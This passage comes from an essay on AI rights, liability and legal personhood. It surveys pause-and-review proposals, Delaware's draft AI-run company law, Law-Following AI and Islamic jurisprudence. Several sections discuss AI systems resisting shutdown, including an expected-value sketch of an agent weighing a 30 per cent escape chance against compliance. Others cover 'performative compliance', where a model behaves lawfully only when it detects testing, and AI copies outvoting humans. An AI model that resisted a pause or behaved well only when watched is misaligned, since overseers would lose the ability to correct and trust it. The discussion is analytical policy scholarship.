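Hoel and Aguirre also argue that even if current systems are conscious, their consciousness is the wrong kind for personhood. A thousand instances that start, stop and exchange notes do not make up one lasting subject, and the problem gets worse as systems become more like swarms. This argument is stronger than their first, though some human cases also test the requirement of a lasting subject. A man with severe amnesia may retain nothing from one hour to the next, but he remains a person. Hoel and Aguirre could answer that he is still one continuing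 subject with one body, even if he cannot remember it. The requirement of valence is also disputable. David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel pleasure or pain, and thinks it would still be wrong to kill one.

Their larger worry is how AI rights would affect humans. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, writes that AI rights inherently mean loss of control, because the purpose of rights is to protect their holders from control. For example, in a town with 10,000 voters, an AI citizen with the right to vote could outvote everyone else by making 10,000 copies of itself. He also expects small rights to lead to larger ones. Delaware is considering allowing AI agents to run companies. Such a company would have the rights that other companies have, including the right to spend money on elections, and the agent could use them to press for more.

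Some protections for AI systems are less likely than others to lead to broader rights. Laws against animal cruelty have not led to voting rights for animals. That is only partly reassuring, because AI systems, unlike animals, can argue for their own interests, and can do so better than most people. Still, a rule against tormenting an AI system for fun gives it no power over anyone. The risk seems to come mainly from rights that confer power, such as the rights to own property, run companies and vote.

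### An off-switch for a person

Several critics of AI rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, fear that such rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. In reply, Alexander and Simon assume that some future AI systems will be natural persons with a right to go on existing. They think present language models do not qualify, and they describe a ban on building systems that would qualify as a possible plan A.

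Alexander and Simon's answer rests on the difference between an off-switch and a kill-switch. If an operator pauses a system and keeps a full copy of its weights and current state, the system can later resume exactly where it stopped. They therefore say that a pause restricts the system's liberty but leaves its existence intact. The law already restricts people's liberty to protect others, for instance through quarantine, pre-trial detention and the commitment of dangerous patients to hospital. A pause may even be milder, because a prisoner lives through his sentence and ages, while a paused system experiences nothing.

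They sketch a procedure based on quarantine:

1. A trusted AI system that is not itself a person watches for signs of danger and pauses any system that shows them.
2. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case, and an agent whom the paused system chose in advance speaks for it.
3. The board restores the system or keeps it paused, and reviews the decision at regular intervals.

If the pause continues, the government might have to show at each review that no new method could make the system safe. Alexander and Simon concede that an endless pause without such reviews would amount to deletion. Permanent deletion would require something like a criminal trial, and might not be available at all where the death penalty is illegal.

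They also think that a guarantee of this kind would make a system less likely to resist. Suppose an agent values its future at 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of escaping if it fights. Fighting is then worth 30, while complying is worth nothing if it means deletion and 90 if it means a pause with a 90 per cent chance of being restored. The guarantee works only if the agent believes it and cares about its own future. An agent that cares only about finishing its task might resist a pause just as hard, because the task cannot be delayed.

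The proposal shows that a right to exist need not rule out an off-switch. It does much less to answer Hoel and Aguirre, who mainly fear what AI persons would do while they were switched on. A review board cannot undo an election, and pausing one copy of a system does not stop others that nobody has found. Alexander and Simon accept that some risk would remain with each system the law preserved, whereas Hoel and Aguirre would not create the rights that require preserving them.

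### Duties without protection, and protection without duties

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate. Societies seem to assign duties and protection separately, since companies have duties without protection and infants have protection without duties to perform.

A legislature could require an AI agent that seeks refunds from hotels not to forge documents without knowing whether the agent was conscious, because the duty exists to protect the hotels. If researchers later found that the agent could suffer, that would be a reason to treat it better, but it would not show that the agent understood fraud or be a reason to let it vote or own a company.

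Hoel would like to make the company's position permanent by building "qualiaphobic" AI, systems designed so that as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply to them. Developers could make them resemble simple systems such as lookup tables, break up their processing so that no unified experience could form, or leave out the features that leading theories require. Hoel thinks a system that knew it was not conscious would have no selfish reason to resist shutdown. It would also spare conscious beings from jobs such as searching files for images of child abuse. The plan is attractive if it works, but a system with no regard for itself could still resist shutdown to finish its task. Véliz's argument also suggests that, if understanding wrong requires feeling, these agents could follow moral rules but never fully grasp the reasons for them.

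Duties and protections are hardest to separate when it comes to punishment. If Sparrow is right, a court can punish an AI agent only if the agent can suffer, and an agent that can suffer has a claim to protection. A state that wanted to punish AI agents in this sense would therefore first have to accept limits on what it could do to them.

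## Which duties and liabilities does the law impose without testing capacity?

People harmed by an AI agent usually want compensation, and a court can often order it without deciding what the agent understood, intended or felt. The rules that allow this predate computers. Some depend only on what a human or company did, and others don't depend on anyone's conduct.

### Tigers, products, employees and ships

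Under strict liability, someone who keeps a tiger must compensate anyone it mauls, however good the cage was and whatever the tiger's mental state. A legislature could extend this rule to AI agents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports the state's allegation that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Under strict liability, a claimant would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents broke in and did damage, not that its safeguards were inadequate.

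It is unsettled whether everyone who deploys an agent should face such a rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that firms might avoid using agents if they had no practical way to manage and insure the risk. It also argues that ordinary negligence law covers more than one might expect, because a deployer need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about. Once similar incidents are public knowledge, claiming that the agent's behaviour was unexpected is therefore a poor defence.

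Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product, even if it was careful. American law has traditionally applied this to tangible goods. The European Union's new directive expressly includes software, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they decide whether it is defective. Suppose a household agent, asked to free up storage, deletes a family's photographs. The family would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that anyone was careless. The hotel that paid $400 on a forged certificate could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons.

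Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud. If a clerk at the travel company had forged the certificate, the company would owe the hotel its $400. An AI agent has no legal duties at present, so strictly speaking instance 612 committed no fraud for which the company could be vicariously liable. The hotel would probably still recover the $400, either by treating the agent as the company's tool or by reclaiming the money as a payment made by mistake. Vicarious liability can still depend on the employee's state of mind, because the employee's tort may itself require intent.

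Ships come closest to being defendants themselves. In an action *in rem* (against a thing), a court arrests the ship. The owner can free it by putting up security, but if nobody does, the court sells the ship and pays the claimants from the proceeds. In 1868 the US Supreme Court held the steamship *China* liable for a collision that was the fault of a pilot New York law required it to take aboard. English judges are less willing to personify ships, and in 1997 the House of Lords treated such an action as one against the owner.

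A ship is a good target for seizure because it is valuable and hard to copy. Seizing instance 612 would achieve little, because the company could start another in seconds and nobody would bid for the old one at auction. An equivalent for AI agents would therefore let the hotel seize the refund service's bank balance or prepaid computing time.

### A chatbot in British Columbia

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. He claimed it after flying, but the airline refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

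In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another. He won C$650.88 in damages.

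The tribunal did not need to consider whether Air Canada's chatbot understood the fare rules, because the airline was at fault for publishing wrong information. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. A case would be harder if an agent did something its operator had no reason to expect. But the tribunal's reasoning is hard to dispute, because if Air Canada had won, a company could have escaped responsibility for its own website by automating it.

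American courts have also considered whether the company that sells the software, rather than the software itself, acted as an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening applications, had acted as the employers' agent.

### A fund or an insurance policy

Some scholars would give each AI agent its own fund, modelled on the *peculium* that a Roman slave managed for his owner. People could check the fund before dealing with the agent, and the agent's owner would normally risk no more than the fund contained. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has called this a "digital peculium".

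But a small fund gives the owner little reason to be careful. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $20,000 would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $50,000 of harm a year on average, so it is well worth buying. But if the fund holds $100,000 and the owner can lose nothing else, the safeguard saves the owner only $5,000 a year on average, so a sensible owner would not buy it.

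Compulsory insurance for the full $1 million would correct this if the insurer charged less for agents with the safeguard. The safeguard would cut the fair premium from $100,000 to $50,000, so the owner would buy it. Britain already has a similar scheme for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 statute, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but this has not become law.

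It is doubtful that insurers could price AI agents accurately. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that, according to sceptics, insurance seems to have done little to improve security practices in cybersecurity, a similar field. Car insurers have decades of accident records, whereas developers replace AI models within months. An insurance requirement may therefore compensate victims long before it makes agents safer.

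### Evidence of human fault

When a claim cannot rely on strict liability or insurance, the claimant often has to prove that some person was at fault, and an AI agent can make this difficult. *Operational Agency* describes a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates further agents, which copy large amounts of publishers' copyrighted material. The publishers cannot sue the agents. The user made a lawful request, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it, while the developer can point out that its product has many lawful uses. Copyright law recognises each of these answers to a claim, so the publishers may have nobody to sue.

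The paper proposes that courts treat three observable features of an AI system as evidence:

- Its pursuit of goals stands in for intent.
- Its ability to predict results stands in for foresight.
- Its safeguards stand in for the standard of care.

A court would then draw a graph connecting the system to everyone who built, adjusted, deployed or instructed it, and divide the fault among them. Suppose CreatorBot predicted that websites would object to the copying, and its developer had not included a check for copyright notices. The court might blame the developer for most of the harm, and it would not have to decide whether CreatorBot really foresaw the objections.

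The proposal is most convincing about safeguards. Leaving out an obvious check is the developer's own act, and courts are used to judging such omissions. An agent's goals are weaker evidence of what any person wanted. When Anthropic looked for the source of one model's biased reasoning, it found no single cause, so a court that treated the bias as evidence of the developer's intent would have been wrong.

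### Law-Following AI

All these rules place duties on people and companies. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law also place duties directly on AI agents, roughly as broad as those that bind human beings. The agents would be "legal actors", with duties but without the rights of a legal person. A separate rule would require developers to design agents that obey the law, at least in high-stakes settings. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse illegal orders, and would not break the law to carry out lawful ones.

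O'Keefe and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert, especially those that governments use. Immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so liability does little to restrain them. At present, a ruler who gives an unlawful order needs human officials to carry it out, and some may refuse. A government staffed by what O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen", which obey orders regardless of the law, would lose that check.

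Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. That is plausible, but a model that can read a law may not obey it. In the test based on EU law, even the best model acted lawfully only 55 per cent of the time.

### Why a duty has to come first

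The law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe compares telling an AI system to follow the law with telling a cow to do so, because no law applies to either. He considers two solutions. Under the "actual" approach, which he prefers, legislators impose real duties on AI agents. Under the "fictive" approach, an agent breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it.

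The fictive approach requires no new legal category, and lawyers already reason in a similar way about the King of England. He is immune from prosecution, but one can still discuss whether something he did would otherwise be unlawful. O'Keefe makes three main arguments against it:

- Agents will increasingly do things that no human could, such as copying themselves or talking to hundreds of people at once. Asking whether a human would have broken the law by doing them may make no sense.
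- Legislators will want rules that apply only to AI agents, and no human being could break those.
- Vicarious liability requires a tort, and an agent without duties cannot commit one.

These arguments show that an agent cannot literally break the law unless it has a duty, but they show less clearly that the law needs agents to be lawbreakers. A farmer can commit an offence by letting a cow wander onto a road, even though the cow cannot commit one. Similarly, legislators could address rules about self-copying to the companies that run agents and extend vicarious liability by statute. The case for giving agents duties of their own is strongest where nobody else is answerable, as when the operator is an immune government or took every reasonable precaution.

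### Objections to Law-Following AI

The legal half of the proposal has precedents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes Spain's "entities without legal personhood", which include investment funds and communities of property owners. They have their own tax numbers and separate assets, and claimants can sue them in their own name. Britain's authorised unit trusts are similar. An AI agent could have a fund of the same kind, a human administrator and a licence that a regulator could withdraw. These examples show that the law can let claimants sue an entity without calling it a "person", though humans still make every decision in an investment fund.

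Hernandez Delgado's main criticism is that an agent trained to obey the law might learn "performative compliance", obeying during tests and breaking the law when oversight is weaker. In experiments, some models have recognised when researchers were testing them and behaved better for that reason. She accepts that O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge how unreliable current training methods are, but finds no technical reason in their article to expect that obedience to law is easier to instil than good values. She recommends tests to reveal agents that obey only when watched, training that makes lawful conduct part of a model's idea of itself, and monitoring after release.

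She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter will look for loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to work out what each law is for, and she thinks that brings back all the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. This second objection goes too far. Judges disagree about the purpose of statutes, but a statute's text, its history and earlier decisions limit what they can plausibly say, whereas an agent told simply to do good would have no such limits.

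More than forty scholars debated the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. They disagreed about whether liability would restrain private companies well enough without the proposal, but few disputed that liability would be weaker for government agents than for human officials. They also discussed how strictly agents should obey the law. People dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators may never have meant some rules to apply every time.

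Another problem is what standard of care to apply to AI systems. Some of language models' judgments about what is reasonable resemble those of human jurors, and both depend more on whether a precaution is common than on what it costs. But some scholars think a reasonable human being is too low a standard for a system that can outperform one. One proposal would count an AI system as unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Applying that test requires only accident figures, so it doesn't depend on a theory of the system's mind.

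However, many laws require a state of mind, so giving an agent duties under them would raise the questions about intent again. In a poll, half the participants thought a court judging a human should look for what the person actually experienced, and half preferred whatever beliefs and aims best explain the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most participants chose the second approach, though many still doubted that AI systems have mental states at all.

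Some participants feared that giving agents duties without rights would distract attention from developers, as Air Canada's argument would have. Others thought it unworkable, because deciding fairly whether an agent broke the law might require giving the agent a lawyer and a right to appeal. The proceedings concede this point but maintain that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

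### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, where more than two million businesses have registered, may soon try a different solution. The Delaware House of Representatives' June draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company without routine human supervision. The company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and through the agent it could sign contracts and own property. Others could sue the company, but only its owner could sue in its name.

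An AIC would have a single owner, called the member, which during the trial would have to be a Delaware company or similar entity. The member would provide the initial cash and keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other things, this means the AIC's assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State to set. In return, the member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless it used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

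The draft is unclear about how much the member could lose. If an AIC owed a victim $10 million, it would no longer be adequately capitalized, so the member would have to add money, and creditors could enforce that obligation. Read literally, this requirement would remove most of the member's protection. But under another section, the member owes nothing for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise".

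A committee with ten voting members, including the state's Attorney General and Chief Justice, would approve each applicant and oversee the trials, which could last up to two years. The Secretary of State would chair it, and could suspend a trial immediately and order the AIC dissolved. There would be no appeal to the courts. The proposal's best-known advocates are Nay, who heads the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, who together wrote *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the official who would run the plan and the founder of the firm building it co-wrote the plan.

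The draft requires no test of the agent's capacities, though the committee would assess whether the applicant understood the project and could shut it down. The draft presumes that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training, and that it intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. A model trained on much of the internet would therefore be presumed to know an enormous amount. If an AIC had run Claude Mythos 5, a court could presume that the model knew it was attacking real systems and leave the AIC to prove otherwise.

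The draft would even give the agent a duty to follow the AIC's operating agreement and the new law, which is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues propose. But the draft sets no penalty for the agent itself.

Supporters argue in Fortune (2026) that the AIC would make an agent's conduct traceable and give victims a definite party to sue for damages. Victims often already have such a party, as Moffatt did. An airline that ran its chatbot through an AIC would have the separate legal entity that Air Canada needed for its argument. The corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the reason to join the trial would be to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the shield is too generous and poorly justified.

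On October 26, 2026, James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to request documents about the plan, including any safety assessments and details of industry's involvement. He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The governor's office replied that it was reviewing the letter. On November 19, Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported that nobody had yet introduced the draft bill in the legislature. Supporters will probably introduce it in 2027.

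### Many companies, one model

Delaware's draft sets the capital requirement separately for each company. This exposes it to the problem Claudio Zucca analysed in November 2026, in which many thinly funded entities share a model and a defect in that model makes pooling their risk ineffective.

To see why, suppose that 1,000 AI-run companies each pay $10,000 a year into a shared pool of $10 million. Each has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $500,000 of harm. The table compares separate defects with a single defect in a model that all the companies use.

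| | Separate defects | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Typical pattern | About 10 incidents every year | None in 99 years out of 100, then 1,000 at once |
| Harm in a very bad year | $10 million | $500 million |
| Share of that harm the pool can pay | All of it | 2 per cent |

With a shared defect, the average harm is the same, but the victims receive two cents on the dollar. Doubling every company's contribution would raise that to only four cents. A regulator who examined each of the thousand companies separately would conclude that each posed a small risk and had adequate funding.

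One answer is to make the model's developer liable for shared defects, since it can find and fix them more cheaply than a thousand customers can. This would give the developer a stronger incentive to prevent the loss, though it would not guarantee payment of the $500 million. Another is for the insurer to limit how many of the companies it covers may use the same model.

### Contracts, blame and protection

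Rules that impose liability without testing capacity can compensate victims and encourage care if there is enough money to pay claims. They also partly address contracts. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract that no human has reviewed. The contract binds the person who used the software, so the software needs no capacity of its own.

This works less well when an agent exceeds its instructions. If a human buyer with authority to spend $1,000 orders $5,000 of toner, and the firm is not bound by the order, the seller can sue the buyer personally for claiming an authority he did not have. An AI agent has nothing to pay with, so either the firm or the seller must bear the loss. It is still unsettled which of them should, and whether an agent should ever make contracts on its own account. Delaware's draft avoids the second question by giving the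 power to contract to the company.

Liability to pay is separate from blame. A victim cannot tell from an insurer's payment whether anyone did wrong, and a careful tiger keeper pays as much as a careless one. If AI agents had legal duties, a court could declare that one of them had broken the law, but that would not make the agent blameworthy, just as an infant who owes money for a broken jar is not to blame for breaking it.

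None of these rules protects an agent for its own sake. A court can auction a ship without considering the ship's interests, and an applicant in Delaware would have to show that it could terminate its agent at any time. If the state shut down a trial, the applicant, not the agent, would have the right to appeal to the committee. Some workshop participants suggested a right to a lawyer, but even that would mainly help courts decide correctly what the agent had done.

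## How do Islamic and Western arguments about AI legal personhood compare?

Delaware's draft would make a company the legal person and let an AI agent run it. Muslim jurists and Western lawyers have also debated whether an AI system could itself be a legal person. Most writers in both debates think present systems should not be legal persons, though their reasons differ.

### An artificial personality

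In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made Sophia, a talking humanoid robot, a citizen. Sitiris and Busari (2024), in *The Legal Capacity (al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, ask whether such a robot could have the rights and responsibilities of a human being. They conclude that it could not, because its choices come from human programming and it does not pass through infancy, discernment and puberty.

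Sitiris and Busari nevertheless think that AI can have an "artificial personality", based on the maxim that everything is permitted unless a clear text forbids it. The maxim suggests that Islamic law would let a legislature create such a status, but it doesn't explain what the status would include or why an AI system should have it. They turn to interdiction and to institutions to answer those questions.

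Abu Hanifa refused to interdict sane adults for wasting their money, but he made exceptions for three people who endanger the public: the reckless mufti, the ignorant doctor, and the bankrupt hirer who takes payment for a service he can't provide. Sitiris and Busari suggest that a state could interdict a dangerous AI system for the same reason. But interdiction normally takes away legal powers that someone already has, and an AI system has no legal powers. Al-Kasani, the twelfth-century Hanafi jurist they cite, also explained that these three were not under interdiction in the strict sense. The authorities stopped the doctor from practising, but if he sold medicine, the sale was still valid. A regulator could stop an AI system from giving medical advice in the same way, without making it a legal person.

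The comparison with institutions is more promising, though Sitiris and Busari don't develop it. In Islamic law an endowment (*waqf*) can own a building and owe a builder for repairs. Its founder chooses its purpose, and a human administrator, who must be sane, runs it. An AI agent that ran an endowment would be in the administrator's position, not the endowment's. The analogy therefore supports giving legal status to a fund that an AI agent manages, which is roughly what Delaware proposes, but not to the agent.

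When AI causes harm, Sitiris and Busari would make the owner pay, as an employer pays for harm an employee causes. They also cite a report about a camel that broke into a garden. The Prophet ruled that people must guard their gardens by day, and that owners must pay for what their animals spoil at night. This followed local custom, since people worked in their gardens during the day and penned their animals at night. Sitiris and Busari infer that liability for AI should change as customs change. If shops generally came to screen automated buyers, for example, a shop that didn't might have to bear some of its own losses. This is the most useful analogy in their paper, but it works equally well for an AI system without legal personality, since the camel wasn't considered a person either.

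### Tool, slave or child

Other Muslim scholars see no need for an artificial personality. Albada (2025), in *The Shariah Guidelines for Programmers and Users in the Artificial Intelligence System*, holds that AI remains a tool in human hands however complex it becomes, and that nobody may escape responsibility by citing the machine's independence. *Legal Capacity of the Intelligent Facilitator and its Impact on Responsibility* (2021) objects even to the phrase "intelligent agent", arguing that calling a program without consciousness or discernment an agent assumes what needs to be proved.

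Classifying AI as a tool does not settle who pays for the damage it does, however. Islamic law distinguishes between someone who does damage directly and someone who causes it indirectly. Under the Mecelle, the direct actor pays even if he meant no harm, while the indirect one generally pays only if he did something wrong. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files although the firm using it took every reasonable precaution. If using the agent counts as acting directly, the firm must pay. If the firm caused the deletion only indirectly, it may owe nothing. A scholar who says that humans always remain responsible has to choose the first reading or accept that some victims will not be compensated.

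Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, treat an AI system as a representative with limited authority. The user is the principal, and the program's code and settings limit what it may do. Classical law requires a representative to have reason, which they agree AI lacks. They answer that the requirement is meant to ensure that the representative can carry out its task, which AI can often do better than a person. They also propose a "functional" discernment, in which a program that rejects an input for breaking the terms of a contract does something similar to a child who refuses a bad bargain. Their reasoning resembles al-Bazdawi's method of asking what each rule is for, and it is more persuasive than repeating that AI has no reason.

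Their main analogy is weaker. They compare an AI system to a slave whose master has authorised him to trade, and say that the master is liable for all the slave's debts. But in al-Quduri's eleventh-century Hanafi textbook, the debts attach to the slave himself. The creditors could have him sold unless his master chose to pay, and any remaining debt had to wait until he was free. The master could lose the slave but not the rest of his fortune, much as a Roman owner normally risked only the peculium. If AI systems were like authorised slaves, the law would limit their owners' liability, which is not the result Saparwadi and colleagues want.

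A discerning child is a better comparison for an AI agent. Hanafi law lets such a child act as someone else's representative, and the obligations fall on the person who appointed her. An eight-year-old could buy cloth for a neighbour, for example, and the neighbour would owe the price. Chopra and White's *Artificial Agents* describes a similar rule in English and American law, under which children who cannot make contracts for themselves can still make them on behalf of adults.

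Saparwadi and colleagues think the user may escape liability if the representative exceeds its authority because someone hacks the system or it behaves in an unforeseen way. They also cite the maxim that whoever takes the benefit must bear the loss, which supports holding the user liable. They propose guarantees and mutual insurance (*takaful*) for cases with several parties, and victims would need these most when the user is not liable.

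### The Doha session

In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy discussed AI at the same Doha session that adopted its resolution on mental illness and capacity. *A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 33 papers that scholars from 20 countries submitted. The eight papers that dealt mainly with capacity all denied that AI can be a *mukallaf*, someone on whom the law places duties, because it lacks full reason, free will and moral awareness. According to the review, without these qualities AI also has no *dhimma* and therefore no capacity to hold rights and duties.

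That last step does not follow from the classical theory. An infant has no developed reason, free choice or moral awareness, yet she has a dhimma and can owe compensation. If an AI system has no dhimma, that must be because it isn't human, or because nobody with the authority to give it one has done so. Its lack of reason explains only why it lacks the capacity to act.

A few scholars were more open. The Malaysian jurist Muhammad Akram Laldin set out three possibilities: AI has no capacity, it has a limited capacity to hold rights and duties, or it might eventually have the capacity to act in certain settings. He suggested AI could have a recognised function in commerce but not in matters that require intention, and that the people who build, own and use it should share responsibility in layers. Another paper proposed a legal entity for AI, with producers, owners and users remaining liable.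 Ashaari and colleagues complain that most of the papers did not distinguish simple programs from possible future systems with general intelligence. This criticism is fair, although they also hold that even general intelligence would lack a soul and so could not bear religious duties.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits the development and use of AI under six conditions, including a lawful purpose, protection of private information, and honesty about how people use it. In one sentence, it recommends studying whether the law may grant AI legal personality, without ruling on the question or supporting the idea. The question was still open because most of the papers on capacity had considered whether AI has reason, and an endowment can own property without having reason.

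Iranian scholars, who draw mainly on Shi'i law, have discussed that question in more detail. *The Legal Effects and Implications of Granting Legal Personality to Artificial Intelligence* (Farajpour, Mahmoudi Moghadam and colleagues, 2026) describes three camps. One considers personality premature and would make full use of existing liability rules. Another wants a new kind of legal person designed for AI. The third would set a system's degree of legal status according to its autonomy and its role in decisions. Some of these scholars argue that legal personality is just a convention that reasonable people adopt because it is useful, as they did for endowments and companies. Farajpour and colleagues reject full personality but propose a "limited and graduated virtual legal personality" for some advanced systems. Such a system could hold limited assets to compensate victims, while producers,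 operators and regulators would keep the main responsibility.

### Reason and the soul

Scholars of *kalam*, the reasoned theology of Islam, have long debated what makes someone responsible for an act. *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) applies that debate to AI and relies mostly on the Mu'tazila school. 'Abd al-Jabbar, one of the school's leading theologians, held that God imposes a duty only on someone who is alive, has a will, can perform the act, knows how to perform it, and can make it happen one way rather than another.

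The paper argues that AI systems lack the reason, intention and soul that responsibility requires. In this tradition, reason includes recognising God and telling right from wrong, as well as drawing conclusions. An act belongs to someone because they intended it, and the paper denies that an AI system's outputs come from intentions. It accepts that AI can "originate" new things from existing material, as people do, but regards this as imitating action without being an agent.

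Experiments can test some of 'Abd al-Jabbar's conditions, such as whether an agent knows a rule and can do otherwise. But the requirement of life excludes every machine in advance, and no experiment can detect a soul. *Kalām, Humans and AI* also describes most existing AI as narrow systems designed for specific tasks, which does not fit the general-purpose models behind today's agents. Correcting this description would not undermine its main argument, since a more capable machine would still have no soul. However, that argument concerns responsibility before God, and an entity can have legal rights without a soul, as an endowment does when it owns property.

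### Trustees, contracts and electronic persons

The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum began much of the Western debate with a 1992 article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. He imagined an AI system serving as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. A trustee who mismanages the property has to compensate the beneficiaries, and one objection is that an AI system would have no money to do so. Solum replied that it could buy insurance. He took more seriously the worry that the system could not use good judgment in situations that the person who set up the trust had not expected.

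Solum then imagined an AI system claiming constitutional rights, such as freedom from slavery. He thought there would be very good reason to treat it as a person if it behaved in the right way and cognitive science showed that the processes behind its behaviour were fairly similar to those of the human mind. He didn't think anyone was likely to face this case soon.

Chopra and White argue that being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personality, since companies, temples and idols have been legal persons and slaves have been denied that status. But they don't think AI systems need personality to make contracts. A court can treat the program as a tool, or as a representative without personality, or it can ask whether the other party reasonably believed that the program's owner agreed to the terms. Making the program a person would only add the ability for someone who dealt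 with it to sue it for exceeding its authority. They consider this a small benefit, because people seldom use that kind of claim, and one with a substantial drawback, because it is hard to say whether many communicating copies of a program are one entity or several.

Migle Laukyte, a legal philosopher, bases a different argument on agency. Lawmakers recognise companies and other organised groups as agents with rights, although they are not human. She argues that an artificial agent should have similar rights if it meets the same conditions, above all being rational and able to interact with others. Her argument assumes that groups have rights because they are agents, but a group's rights also serve its members. An AI agent has no members, so a reason to respect its contracts would have to come from elsewhere, such as the interests of the people who trade with it.

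In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several solutions to liability for robots, including giving the most sophisticated ones the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics urged the Commission not to create this status. The Commission never proposed it. In October 2020, in the resolution that called for compulsory insurance, the Parliament said that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary. The EU's 2024 AI Act does not give them legal personality either.

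The best-known objection is from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who argued in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that electronic persons would shield human beings from liability. A company could assign its riskiest work to an electronic person with almost no money. Victims could sue it but recover nothing, and prison would not punish it. Bryson and her colleagues accept that a legislature can create such persons, but they think it should weigh the benefits against the harm to people's existing legal rights, and they conclude that the harm is clearly greater.

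Companies already shield their owners in a similar way, and a lawmaker could require an electronic person to hold a fund or carry insurance. If the fund or insurance were large enough, the shield would do much less harm. But the money would be what reduced the harm, and compulsory insurance can provide money without creating a new legal person. Bryson and her colleagues therefore have the better argument about liability, unless some kind of harm turns out to be impossible to cover without legal personhood.

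### Personhood as a bundle

Lawyers often define a legal person as anything that has legal rights or duties. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, considers this too broad. Suppose a legislature banned cruelty to household robots because people thought the robots could feel pain. If the robots really mattered for their own sake, the ban would give them a right, but their owners could still sell or scrap them. Animals are in this position now, and they are not generally considered legal persons. Kurki would probably call the robots persons if nobody could own them and trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

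Like the Law Commission, Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of features. Some are passive and require nothing of the person who has them, such as an infant's right not to be harmed. Others are active, and consist of duties and of powers that someone exercises by acting. He argues that only a being that matters for its own sake can be a purely passive person, as an infant is. An AI system that doesn't matter in this way could be a person only because of what it can do. It would not have to experience anything, because a trading partner only needs to be able to rely on it to keep an agreement.

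Kurki also measures how far the property an AI system controls is separate from its owner's and how freely the system can use its legal powers, two things that people often confuse. The table applies these measures to four of his examples and to Maryam, the Hanafi heiress.

| Arrangement | Separate from someone else's property? | Free to act alone? |
|---|---|---|
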